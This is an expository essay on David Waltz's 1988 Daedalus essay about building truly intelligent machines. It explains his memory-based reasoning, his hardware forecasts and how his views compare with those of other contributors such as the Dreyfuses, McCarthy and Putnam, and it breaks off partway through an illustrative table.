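# David Waltz in the 1988 Daedalus debate on artificial intelligence

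## The 1988 Daedalus issue and the state of AI behind it

The Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus* (volume 117, number 1), the quarterly journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Its editor, Stephen Graubard, gathered fourteen essays on artificial intelligence (AI) by computer scientists, brain scientists, philosophers and others. They appeared while researchers were arguing over the field's basic method. Since the 1950s, most AI researchers had written programs that followed explicit rules. By 1988, a growing number wanted machines that learned from examples, using networks that loosely imitate the brain.

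David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University and the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, contributed "The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines". He held that people could build such machines, perhaps within the authors' lifetimes, but not by the methods AI had relied on. Waltz accepted much of the case against established AI but was more hopeful about the final goal than several fellow contributors, an unusual combination. He also gave dates and prices for part of his forecast, so later readers can check it.

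### How the issue came about

Planning had begun by late 1985. Herman Feshbach, the Academy's president, called a small meeting to discuss what an issue on AI might cover, and a planning conference at the Academy set the agenda. The planners wanted several generations of researchers and insisted on including critics. Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a grant and lent its conference rooms, where the authors discussed early drafts. In the preface to the issue, Graubard calls those discussions "animated and contentious".

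Discussion of AI shifted toward connectionism, the approach based on brain-like networks, while the issue was in preparation. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalls that nobody at a planning meeting he attended in late 1985 predicted how soon connectionism would dominate, and that he would not have believed such a prediction. By January 1987 the *New York Times Book Review* had carried an article on connectionism as a counterrevolution in the study of the mind. Papert says the essays in the issue reflect this wider movement more than any deliberate plan.

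The book edition, Graubard's *The Artificial Intelligence Debate* (1988), came out on 3 October. The MIT Press paperback was titled *The Artificial Intelligence Debate: False Starts, Real Foundations* (1988), which was more pointed than the journal's title.

### Symbolic AI

Symbolic AI, which several contributors call "traditional AI", builds intelligence from explicit symbols and programmed rules for manipulating them. A symbol is a pattern in the machine's memory that stands for something, such as an object or a property. In Daedalus, John McCarthy, who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", gives the example of a program that stores the rule that any *x* that is a vegetable and is purple is an eggplant. It also stores the facts that Gertrude is a vegetable and that Gertrude is purple. To conclude that Gertrude is an eggplant, the program needs a general procedure for putting "Gertrude"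 in place of *x*, so that it can match the rule's conditions to the facts. A person can read every step and correct any rule that is wrong.

Early results were encouraging. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Its proof of one theorem was shorter than the book's. According to the writer Pamela McCorduck, *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined an article about the proof that listed the program as a co-author.

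Newell and Simon later stated the assumption behind this work as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a real device, such as a computer, that can create, change and destroy symbols, and can carry out the processes that some of its symbols stand for. The hypothesis is that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including the human brain, is a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. If both claims are true, it doesn't matter whether the device is made of neurons or transistors, and AI researchers can study the mind without studying the brain.

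Such programs usually solved problems by heuristic search. Waltz describes the possible solutions as a tree that branches at each decision, with the program starting at the root. The difficulty is the number of branches. With ten choices at every step, a ten-step plan has ten billion possible versions. The program therefore uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which branches to try first. If a branch fails, the program goes back to an earlier decision and tries another.

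Heuristic search was also central to expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow specialty and were the field's main commercial success. The first, DENDRAL, was begun in the mid-1960s by a Stanford group led by Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg to work out the composition of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. McCorduck divides an expert system into a knowledge base of facts, methods and rules of thumb, a database about the objects in question, and an "inference engine" that draws conclusions from the two. By 1988 expert systems were a business worth many millions of dollars. But people usually had to supply the rules by hand, and a rule written for one program was seldom useful in another. McCarthy, a supporter of the symbolic approach, compared the existing ways of teaching programs to "education by brain surgery".

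### Connectionism and its revival

Connectionism starts from simple units that resemble neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the earliest version in 1943. Jack Cowan and David Sharp, an applied mathematician and a physicist, explain it in Daedalus. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplying each by a number called a weight, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each equal to 1 when active and 0 when not, and switches on only when

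*x* + *y* − 2 ≥ 0.

It then computes "and", because both inputs must be active. If the 2 is changed to a 1, the same unit computes "or". The unit's behaviour depends on its numbers, so a network can learn if there is some method for adjusting them.

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built such learning networks and called them perceptrons. In 1969 Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what one-layer networks could and could not do. Support was declining by then, for reasons the contributors dispute, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded projects remained.

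The main change in the 1980s was in the training of networks with "hidden" units, which lie between input and output. These networks can do things that a one-layer perceptron cannot, but it is hard to tell which of their many connections caused a mistake. Back-propagation deals with this by working backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. Several researchers published versions in 1985 and 1986, and the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues, made the approach widely known.

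The best-known demonstration was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud without giving it any pronunciation rules. It took in seven characters at a time through 203 input units, passed signals through 80 hidden units, and produced speech sounds through 26 output units. In one experiment, it trained on about 1,000 words of a child's speech. After some 50,000 presentations, it pronounced that text with about 95% accuracy, and it scored 78% on a further 439 words from the same child, many of them new to it. The skill was still narrow, and Cowan and Sharp note that the network handled ambiguities of grammar and meaning poorly.

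Brain science supplied another reason for interest. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that the brain forms a percept in little more than ten times the reaction time of a single neuron. That leaves time for only a few steps in sequence, so perception cannot be a long search through possibilities one by one, and large numbers of neurons must be working at once. The argument is strong for sight and hearing but weaker for slow, deliberate reasoning, where Schwartz says only that the assumption of serial search becomes suspect.

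New parallel computers, which run many processors together, also made large networks easier to imagine. Papert doubts that they explain the revival. He writes that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and that researchers could have done them in 1970. He attributes the enthusiasm to cultural causes, such as the prestige of biology and a general turn towards "holistic" thinking. His argument about small computers weakens the hardware explanation more than it weakens the explanation based on new training methods.

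### Waltz and Thinking Machines

Waltz had made his name in symbolic AI. For his 1972 doctoral work at MIT, he wrote a program that interpreted line drawings of solid objects with shadows. A line might be an outer edge, an inner corner or the border of a shadow. The program first listed every physically possible reading at each point where lines met. It then compared neighbouring points and removed any reading that did not fit with those next to it. Each removal could rule out further readings, and this often left a single interpretation of the whole scene with little need for search. Other researchers developed the technique into the field of constraint propagation.

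After teaching at the University of Illinois, Waltz joined Thinking Machines in 1984. The company made the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. There he and Craig Stanfill developed memory-based reasoning, in which a computer judges a new case by finding the most similar cases in its memory. Waltz left in 1993 for the NEC Research Institute, where he became president, and moved to Columbia University in 2003. He led the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 1997 to 1999.

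In 1988, Waltz had a commercial interest in the argument. So did Daniel Hillis, another contributor, who had co-founded Thinking Machines. Waltz wrote in Daedalus that AI would need massively parallel hardware, and he used his employer's Connection Machine as the example. He called it probably the fastest computer in the world and estimated that it cost about one-twentieth as much as conventional supercomputers for the same amount of computing. The note on his essay's first page gave his post at the company, so readers could take his interest into account. That interest is relevant mostly to these hardware claims, since his objections to rules and search didn't depend on which company sold the computers. Waltz thought the new parallel systems were "more brainlike" in many ways, but Schwartz, another contributor, listed the Connection Machine among computers whose internal wiring was highly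 artificial.

### The fourteen essays

Graubard blames some of the field's quarrels on its name. The words "artificial intelligence" helped to create a community of researchers, he writes, but they also encouraged exaggerated promises, which gave critics an easy target. He asks readers to treat the issue as "a collection of dialogues" and not as a contest between believers and opponents. In one dialogue, some authors stress what AI has achieved and may soon achieve, and others see a marathon in which the runners have covered only the first few yards. A second concerns the field's assumptions about knowledge. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), the online edition, lists the essays in this order:

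| Author | Essay | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Seymour Papert | One AI or Many? | Both camps are wrong to seek one universal mechanism; AI should study how kinds of knowing differ. |
| Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus | Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain | Symbolic AI drove out neural networks too early, helped by a philosophical prejudice. |
| Robert Sokolowski | Natural and Artificial Intelligence | Thinking includes quotation, making distinctions and desire; whether machines can do these is open. |
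| Pamela McCorduck | Artificial Intelligence: An Aperçu | AI is a real science of intelligent behaviour, with effects as far away as the visual arts. |
| Jack Cowan and David Sharp | Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence | Truly intelligent robots are a very long way off; the two approaches will eventually join. |
| Jacob Schwartz | The New Connectionism | Brain science will advance greatly but knows too little as yet to guide computer design. |
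| George Reeke and Gerald Edelman | Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence | AI, connectionism included, neglects biology; it needs systems that adapt by selection, without programs. |
| Daniel Hillis | Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior | Intelligence might arise from simple parts in a system its builders do not fully understand. |
| David Waltz | The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines | Intelligent machines are possible, but need memory and learning more than search. |
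| Anya Hurlbert and Tomaso Poggio | Making Machines (and Artificial Intelligence) See | Vision is a form of intelligence; both camps should first work out what a system has to compute. |
| Sherry Turkle | Artificial Intelligence and Psychoanalysis | AI based on many interacting inner agents could lend support to psychoanalysis. |
| Hilary Putnam | Much Ado About Not Very Much | AI is a branch of engineering and has so far shed no real light on the mind. |
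| Daniel Dennett | When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence | AI has solved no ancient riddle of the mind, but it disciplines philosophers' imagination. |
| John McCarthy | Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence | Machines should store general facts as logical sentences; common sense requires extensions to logic. |

The issue discusses Newell, Simon, Minsky, Rumelhart and McClelland, but none of them wrote an essay for it. Newell did sit on its advisory board. Readers therefore learned about the physical symbol system hypothesis and the connectionists' main book largely from other people's accounts.

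Graubard does not name Waltz in the preface, but one remark comes close to Waltz's position. Graubard reports no general agreement that powerful new computers working on "principles of associative memory" would quickly make major advances in simulating the brain. Waltz wanted to build on associative memory, the recall of stored patterns by their similarity to a new one, but he expected the work to take decades.

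## Waltz's case that truly intelligent machines could be built

### Three obstacles

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz lists three problems researchers would have to solve. They had no science of cognition, so nobody knew how to organise a machine that could perceive, remember, reason and decide what to attend to. They would have to engineer the software, sensors and moving parts of a complete system. They also needed far better hardware. Waltz estimated that the most powerful computers of the day had about one four-millionth of the brain's processing power and memory.

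Waltz expected machines to absorb book knowledge quite easily once encyclopedias and dictionaries were in machine-readable form. But he thought deep understanding also requires perception and a grasp of the physical and social world. People get much of this from inborn structures that make them notice some features of their experience and treat those as important. He thought it would be extremely difficult to describe such structures and build them into a machine.

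On software, Waltz relied on Frederick Brooks, who had written about building a large operating system at IBM. Brooks argued that adding more and more people to a programming project does not speed it up, and Waltz put the best team size at about five. Waltz reasoned that an intelligent system would be far larger than anything programmers had attempted, so no team could write all of it by hand, and it would have to learn much of its structure from experience. The rest of the essay builds on this requirement, because Waltz's main objection to symbolic AI is that people have to supply its rules.

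He thought hardware would probably be the easiest of the three problems. It is also the only one for which he gave dates.

### The case against rules and search

Waltz accepted Alan Turing's result that ordinary computers can in principle compute anything that is computable, but he disputed the idea that the mind works by heuristic search through word-like symbols.

Waltz argued that AI researchers had adopted heuristic search partly because it was easy to program on serial computers, which carry out one instruction at a time. Work in psychology had also encouraged this approach. In the 1950s psychologists often asked people to describe their thoughts while solving a problem, and the descriptions sounded like trial and error. The resulting programs worked under easy conditions, where a user chose the problem, only a few actions were available, and speed seldom mattered. A machine with common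 sense would have to choose its own goals and actions in an immense range of situations, and Waltz could not see how any extension of heuristic search would manage this.

Rules had a further weakness, which McCarthy had pointed out years earlier and called the "qualification problem". Suppose a programmer writes the rule that if *x* is a bird, then *x* can fly. Penguins and ostriches are exceptions, so the programmer adds the condition that *x* is not a flightless bird. But a bird also won't fly if it is dead, has pinioned wings, has its feet stuck in cement, or has been trained with electric shocks not to try. Waltz credits these examples to Minsky. However many conditions the programmer adds, someone can think of another case that breaks the rule. The Dreyfuses make a similar point in their essay.

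Waltz also doubted that words are fine-grained enough to serve as the units of thought. He compared conversation to charades, in which the speaker gives a few clues and the listener uses them to recall a much larger store of shared memories. A person can feel embarrassed without thinking of the word, or solve a problem by picturing a diagram. If he was right, a program that stores sentences leaves out most of their meaning.

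### McCarthy's reply from logic

In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. In McCarthy's example, if you learn that he owns a car, you may conclude that you can ask him for a ride. If you then learn that the car is in the garage for repair, you drop the conclusion. Nonmonotonic logic lets a program withdraw conclusions in this way.

McCarthy favoured a version called circumscription, in which the program assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Suppose it must decide whether someone can cross a river by boat. The boat might leak or lack oars, or there might be a fence down the middle of the river. Nobody could list every obstacle in advance, so the program assumes that the only obstacles are those it can infer from its facts. If it can infer none, it concludes that the person can cross by boat, but it reconsiders if facts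 added later imply an obstacle.

This directly answers the problem about birds, but Waltz was pessimistic about it. He cited a 1986 paper by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, and McCarthy discusses McDermott's challenge in the same issue of *Daedalus*. In the "Yale shooting problem", someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. A person concludes that Fred dies. A program that minimises abnormal events finds two equally good stories, one in which Fred dies and another in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. Each contains one abnormality, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the obvious story.

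McCarthy reported that Vladimir Lifschitz had found a formulation that gives the right answer, though he expected it to need further modification. McCarthy also defended logic more broadly, arguing that a fact written as a sentence can serve many purposes and that the person who supplies it need not know how the program will use it. But he described a general store of such facts, usable by any program, as "still a goal", and said that human-level intelligence might take five years or five hundred.

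Circumscription removes the need to list every exception inside every rule. But someone must still supply the fact that cement on a bird's feet is an obstacle to flying, or the machine must learn it. Lifschitz's success with one short story did little to settle the larger question of how a machine would get such knowledge, which was the question that worried Waltz.

### Reasoning from stored cases

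Waltz's alternative begins with memory. He and Stanfill thought that people may solve problems more by looking things up than by searching, and that what they look up is more like a particular episode than a rule. In an invented example of their method, memory-based reasoning, a computer holds records of three past patients, and a doctor enters a new patient who has a fever, a cough and a rash.

| Stored patient | Fever | Cough | Rash | Diagnosis | Distance from new patient |
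|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | influenza | 1.0 |
| B | yes | no | yes | measles | 0.5 |
| C | no | yes | no | common cold | 1.5 |

The simplest method would count the differences. Patient A differs from the new patient only in having no rash, and patient B only in having no cough, so the two would tie. Memory-based reasoning breaks the tie by giving more weight to symptoms that better predict the diagnosis.

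*Trading MIPS and Memory* (Creecy and Masand 1992), which Waltz co-wrote, explains one way to calculate the weights. To weight a symptom, the program finds the fraction of patients with that symptom who had each diagnosis, squares each fraction, and adds the squares. In the example, the only stored patient with a rash had measles, so rash has a weight of 1² = 1. Of the two patients with a fever, one had influenza and one had measles, so fever has a weight of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Cough also has a weight of 0.5. When two patients differ on a symptom, the program now adds that symptom's weight to the distance between them. Patient B is nearest, so the program suggests measles.

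On the Connection Machine, each stored case had its own processor. The computer sent the new case to every processor, and they all calculated their distances from it at once. If the best matches were close enough, the computer used their outcomes to classify the new case. People taught the system by adding more records. The distance also gave a rough measure of confidence, so the system could detect when nothing in its memory resembled the new case. Waltz (1987), in *Connectionist Models*, described this as an advantage over rules, which can fail completely just outside the situations they were written for.

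Waltz overstated one point when he wrote that an exact match allows a decision "with certainty", because two patients can have the same recorded symptoms and different illnesses.

Waltz acknowledged that the experimental medical system had other limits. It did not use patients' histories, and it could not work out that the right dose of a drug depends on a patient's weight. It also could not reason from a stereotype and its variations, the way research suggested people do.

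The best practical evidence came later, from the United States census. The Census Bureau had to sort an estimated 22 million written answers about people's work into 232 industry categories and 504 occupation categories. Creecy and Masand compared the Bureau's expert system with a memory-based program that held 132,247 answers people had already classified. The memory-based program could handle about 60% of returns as accurately as human clerks, while the expert system could handle 47%. It took four person-months to build, compared with 192 for the expert system. Waltz put the reduction at 98% in *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's*. The person-month figures exclude the work of preparing the stored answers, which both projects needed. Clerks had coded each answer three times, and experts had reviewed them.

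The census test also showed why it can be risky to rely on a programmer's sense of what matters. "Attorney" and "attorneys" look interchangeable, but 98% of the uses of the plural belonged to the legal services industry, compared with 68% for the singular. The result supports Waltz's claim that examples can be cheaper and better than hand-written rules. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the Bureau had fixed the categories in advance and the program did not have to choose its own problem.

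### Combining memory with logic

Waltz wanted to keep symbolic AI, and in the near term he favoured hybrids in which an associative memory proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks it. In the example above, the memory would propose measles because of patient B. The symbolic program would then check whether the cough, the one difference between the patients, matters. If it does, the memory could suggest a smaller problem to solve next. Because the memory supplies a likely conclusion, the program avoids searching through an enormous number of possibilities.

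Waltz did not think such hybrids would fully explain human thought. He looked to Minsky's society of mind for the final design. In that theory, a mind is made up of a great many simple agents, each specialized in one thing and active only when that thing occurs. He saw a loose parallel with his own systems, in which each stored case could count as an agent.

Waltz also used the theory to explain logic. An infant first has separate agents for separate events, such as a dropped block falling or a flame hurting. As similar events recur, new agents form that record what they have in common. Cuts, pinches and burns become linked to a general idea of pain, and later to the idea of cause. Eventually the child can reason that someone who breaks a promise may make other people angry. The child's behaviour now follows logical rules even though nobody has put any rules in. Waltz admitted that this description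 was not precise enough to serve as a program design.

### Why learning needs built-in structure

Waltz thought it very unlikely that a large enough network could learn everything. A network that learns from rewards and punishments must assign credit or blame to the right units. Researchers had made reasonable progress on cases where the reward comes straight after the action. If it comes much later, the system must store its earlier states and determine which of them led to the result, and that problem remained unsolved. Waltz expected the available learning methods to produce individual modules of an intelligent system, but not its overall organisation.

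Waltz cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues, who had found that two-month-olds show surprise when objects disappear or seem to pass through each other, before they could have learned by touch that objects do not do this. Newborn horses can walk and avoid obstacles within minutes of birth. In the 1987 paper, Waltz also argued that if brains could organise themselves completely, that simpler method would have evolved first. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. A foal may have inborn abilities because it needs them at once to survive, while a machine protected by its builders could learn more slowly.

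Cowan and Sharp (1988), in *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the need for built-in structure. They noted that the brain's inborn wiring is the product of a billion years of evolution, and asked whether researchers could expect to compress that into a few decades. They thought rapid progress unlikely until people understood how the brain embodies ideas and intentions. Waltz agreed that such structure was needed but was more willing to believe that engineers could supply it.

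### The hardware forecast

Waltz set a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day, and asked when it would buy a machine to match the brain. A Connection Machine cost about $4 million and processed about 3.6 × 10¹² bits per second. The budget would buy five, which together would process 1.8 × 10¹³ bits per second, or one four-millionth of the brain's rate by Waltz's estimate. He assumed that computers would become a thousand times faster every ten years. Two decades would give a millionfold gain, and the remaining factor of four would take about two more years. He gave 2012 as the date, which left a little room for delay.

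Memory would take longer. Waltz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes. Two gigabytes, or 2 × 10⁹ bytes, cost about $1 million, so enough memory to match the brain would cost

(4 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2 × 10⁹) × $1 million = $20 trillion.

This was roughly ten times the national debt of the United States. But the price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of a million in 30 years, to $20 million. Waltz based his date of 2017 on this trend, although he expected affordable disks with the same capacity well before then.

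Waltz had firmer evidence for the memory date than for the processing date. For processing, he started with a thousandfold gain, the stated goal of a ten-year programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and projected that rate of improvement forward for more than another decade.

Both brain estimates came from Schwartz, who thought the brain had about 10¹¹ neurons, or possibly ten times as many, and about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. He allowed one byte for each synapse's long-term strength and four for its short-term chemical state. His totals were about 10¹⁶ bytes of long-term memory, roughly the same amount of short-term data, and up to 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. He warned that such figures were uncertain by a factor of about 100.

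Waltz does not show how he got from these figures to his own. His memory total is consistent with 10¹² neurons, the top of Schwartz's range, and 40,000 bytes of synapse data per neuron. His processing figure is roughly consistent with the same neuron count. Waltz therefore seems to have chosen a demanding target, which made his dates later. But he expected such rapid progress that even a 100-fold error in his estimate of the brain's memory would move the 2017 date by only ten years.

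Schwartz was less hopeful than Waltz about computing power. He expected the largest supercomputers of the next decade to reach about one-millionth of the brain's processing rate, while Waltz's schedule had a $20 million machine coming within a factor of about 4,000 of the brain's rate by then. Schwartz added that far less computing might be enough if anyone could discover what the brain's activity amounts to in logical terms.

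Hillis, Waltz's colleague at Thinking Machines, reached a very different figure for memory by estimating how much a person learns. Experiments on memorising syllables suggested that people learn at most about 100 bits per second. A 20-year-old who had learned at that rate for 16 hours a day, and forgotten nothing, would know less than 50 billion bits. The true rate seemed to be only a few bits per second, so Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of 100. Existing computers could hold that much, and at the price Waltz quoted, the memory would have cost about $60,000.

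Schwartz's estimate counted the physical state of every synapse, while Hillis's counted what a person has learned, stored as compactly as possible. Hillis also assumed that people do not keep most of what they see, and said that storing images directly would raise his figure considerably. Waltz's approach depended on storing large amounts of fairly literal experience, so Hillis's total would probably have been too small for it.

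Neither Waltz nor Hillis thought that hardware alone would produce intelligence. Hillis called his vision of an artificial mind "just a dream". Waltz wrote that understanding the mind, gathering the knowledge and engineering the software would probably take until "well beyond 2017". Even a suitable machine might need 20 years to learn what an adult knows, as people do, and researchers would probably have to run more than one such experiment. He wrote that affordable hardware to match the brain within about 30 years "seems certain", but his hope of building truly intelligent machines "perhaps within our lifetimes" depended on several unsolved problems.

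### What the machines would be like

Waltz expected intelligent machines to seem alien. Unlike people, they might recall vast amounts of information perfectly. They would have no recognisable human emotions unless someone programmed them in, and no motivation in the ordinary sense. Human drives such as hunger and care for children evolved because they help the species survive, but machines would not have evolved. Waltz thought engineers might still find it useful to give machines something like frustration or confusion, to help the machines decide when to give up on a task or ask for advice.

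Waltz (1999) later argued in *The Importance of Importance*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, that intelligence exists because it helps an organism survive. This view makes it harder to treat motives as optional, as he had in 1988.

Waltz suggested that a machine might live for years as one individual and then become many if someone copied its internal code onto other hardware, with each copy having different experiences from then on. Nothing similar happens to people, and Waltz left open what kind of intelligence this would be. He also wondered whether a machine that could not die would understand how people feel about death, and whether a machine needs emotions of its own to understand human ones.

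The essay's last endnote quotes Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Waltz found them ironic because he expected the first highly intelligent mobile robots to be in tanks and fighter aircraft. He had some reason to expect this, since his processing forecast relied on the goals of a military research programme.

Waltz expected intelligent machines to have profound effects on industry, defence, government, the arts and people's ideas about themselves, but he proposed no particular laws or institutions. He argued that such machines were likely enough to justify starting "study and policy planning now", although he thought the hardware was about 30 years away and the science of cognition hardly existed.

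## What Waltz shared with the sceptical philosophers, and where they parted

In the *Daedalus* issue, Waltz agreed with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Hilary Putnam, and with Hubert's co-author Stuart Dreyfus, that symbolic AI could not produce general intelligence. The other three had less hope than Waltz that anything else soon would.

The sceptical philosophers seldom discussed Waltz. The Dreyfuses mention one of his early programs in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, and Waltz refers readers to that essay when he introduces the physical symbol system hypothesis. Waltz doesn't mention Putnam or Robert Sokolowski, and neither mentions him, so any comparison has to draw on their separate arguments. The only contributors who really argue with each other are Putnam and Daniel Dennett, who answer each other by name.

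### Common sense as know-how

The Dreyfuses trace symbolic AI to an old philosophical assumption that understanding something means having a theory of it. Such a theory breaks a subject into basic elements that mean the same in every context, and gives rules connecting them. This approach works in physics. Leibniz thought it would also work for the skills of tradespeople, which he regarded as theories nobody had yet written down. The Dreyfuses argue that Newell and Simon turned this assumption into a research programme.

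Martin Heidegger argued that someone using a hammer is exercising a skill, in a setting of tools, purposes and social roles, and need not represent any of this mentally as facts. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his later work, argued that it makes no sense to talk about the simple parts of a chair without some purpose in view.

Heidegger's mentor, Edmund Husserl, had already spent 25 years trying to spell out how people represent everyday objects. He kept having to include more of what people take for granted, and at 75 he concluded that the task was infinite. In 1973 Minsky proposed that computers store knowledge in "frames". A frame is an outline of a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details and default values to fill them. The Dreyfuses thought this was very like Husserl's project and would run into the same trouble.

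From about 1965 to 1975, researchers at MIT tried to write programs that needed very little knowledge by limiting them to "microworlds", or small isolated domains. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for example, obeyed commands about a simple world of blocks. The Dreyfuses put Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings in this group. Researchers hoped to make microworlds more realistic and then combine them. The Dreyfuses argue that this could not work, because the worlds of business or the theatre make sense only to people who already share ordinary human concerns, and combining microworlds cannot produce those concerns. After 1975 the field had to face the commonsense knowledge problem, the difficulty of giving a machine the everyday understanding that people take for granted. The Dreyfuses say this problem had blocked all theoretical progress for a decade.

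This is a fair criticism of Waltz's early program as a route to general intelligence. The program relied on a complete list of the ways lines can meet in a drawing, and there is no such list for everyday life. But by 1988 Waltz also thought that symbolic methods would not scale up, so the example doesn't count against his later proposals.

AI researchers reasoned that the commonsense knowledge problem must have a solution, since people have solved it. The Dreyfuses reply that people may not normally use commonsense knowledge. People may instead have know-how, which the Dreyfuses define as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". A child who plays with solids and liquids every day for years may simply learn typical examples of each, and typical ways of responding to them. In that case there may be no theory of everyday physics to find.

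This is close to Waltz's view that people solve problems by recalling earlier episodes. Waltz also wrote that people are generally unaware of using rules, and that a finite set of rules can't capture everything in a set of examples, any more than a set of sentences can completely describe a picture. In his 1987 paper, he cited psychological research showing that people organise categories around typical members, without strict definitions. In a later article, the Dreyfuses described the change similarly, writing that programmers no longer needed a theory of a skill, only an algorithm that let the computer acquire it.

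Memory-based reasoning keeps each case as an explicit record, while the Dreyfuses doubted that skills consist of stored representations. A neural network fits their description better, because it keeps what it has learned in the strengths of its connections.

The Dreyfuses would also have had reason to object to Waltz's hybrids of associative memory and symbolic checking. They considered a general scheme for combining pattern recognition with logic and called it premature. They argued that people rely on background understanding to see what is relevant, even in logic. A program that checks whether a patient's cough makes measles less likely needs knowledge of coughs and measles. If programmers supply that knowledge as rules, they face the commonsense knowledge problem again at the checking stage.

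### When two cases count as the same

The Dreyfuses warned that neural networks might meet the commonsense knowledge problem too. A useful network has to generalise, which means responding correctly to new examples of the same type as those it learned from. But the same examples can fit more than one type. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles the last, and with 7 if the gaps grow by one. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may say that it has failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it was following a different rule.

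Designers deal with this by restricting the network to certain kinds of generalisation. With enough examples, it settles on the one the designer had in mind. This works for small problems, but in real life a sensible generalisation depends on the context. The Dreyfuses argue that such a network has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context. They suggest that a network may need to share the brain's size, structure and initial connections to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it must also have human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured.

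The same question arises for Waltz's memory-based reasoning, although the Dreyfuses did not apply this argument to it. The computer finds the nearest stored case by comparing attributes, and someone has to choose which attributes to record.

Waltz has a partial answer, because the program itself calculates how much each attribute matters. In the earlier example, the new patient had a fever, a cough and a rash, and the nearest stored case was patient B, who had measles. Suppose the hospital uses the same records to decide whether it must report the new case to the health authorities. Of the three stored cases, only the measles case had to be reported. The two stored patients with a cough had different diagnoses, but neither case had to be reported. Cough therefore predicts the outcome perfectly, and its weight rises from 0.5 to 1. Rash still has a weight of 1. The new patient is now as far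 from B, who had no cough, as from A, who had no rash. The program's measure of similarity therefore changes with the question.

But a person chose the question, and the program can weigh only what is in the records. If a new drug caused the rash and nobody recorded which drugs the patients were taking, no weighting will reveal the cause.

Waltz thought a complete machine would need built-in structure. He asked how else anyone could learn from scratch "what the meaningful units of the world are", and cited Immanuel Kant's view that the mind imposes order on raw experience. So he and the Dreyfuses agreed that examples alone are not enough, but they differed over how human a machine would have to be. Waltz thought that machines would need senses, including touch and smell, but expected the machines to seem alien even so. He wrote that nobody knew how closely a machine had to match the brain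 to learn properly, and he left open what kind of body it would need.

The Dreyfuses make a good case that similarity depends on needs and purposes, but it doesn't follow that the needs must be human, since a dog generalises well enough to live as a dog. Their objection is stronger for a machine that has to deal with people, and Waltz's own account of language adds to it. He thought words were clues that prompt a listener to recall shared memories. If he was right, a machine with very different memories may often recall the wrong ones.

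### Putnam on background knowledge

Putnam, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, asks whether AI has taught us anything important about the mind, and is inclined to answer no. He recalls a well-known AI researcher saying that machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program and pointed out that someone had to revise it for each new story. He dismisses expert systems as "high-speed data-base searchers" that don't model any interesting mental capacity. Memory-based reasoning relies even more on search, but Waltz thought that looking things up might be much of human reasoning.

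Putnam bases his pessimism on evolution. The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer in a shop full of spare parts, who wonders whether a bicycle wheel might work in some other device. If evolution made the mind this way, natural intelligence may have no single "Master Program", only billions of separate tricks, and researchers might never get very far in simulating it.

The best hope for a Master Program would be a general method of induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones. Putnam doubts that anyone can find one. Scientists accepted general relativity after very few successful predictions, partly because it was elegant, and nobody has a useful formal measure of elegance. Induction also requires a sense of similarity, which often can't be judged by appearance. Knives look different from one another, but people make them all to cut or stab, so a machine has to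 understand purposes to recognise one. Putnam suspects that people are born with an ability to imagine themselves in other people's situations.

Putnam takes another example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. Ukuk, who lives in Alaska, speaks Inuit. We obviously shouldn't predict that Ukuk will stop being able to speak it on entering the hall, though past cases seem to support that prediction. Goodman answers that the prediction conflicts with a better-established regularity, which is that people don't lose a language by going somewhere new. Putnam replies that even as a child he would have known not to make the prediction, without any idea how often either regularity had held. Perhaps people are born inclined to believe one and not the other.

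Putnam did not try this example on Waltz's method, but it is a useful test. Suppose a computer holds two records:

| Person | Entered Emerson Hall? | Spoke Inuit before? | Speaks Inuit now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard student | yes | no | no |
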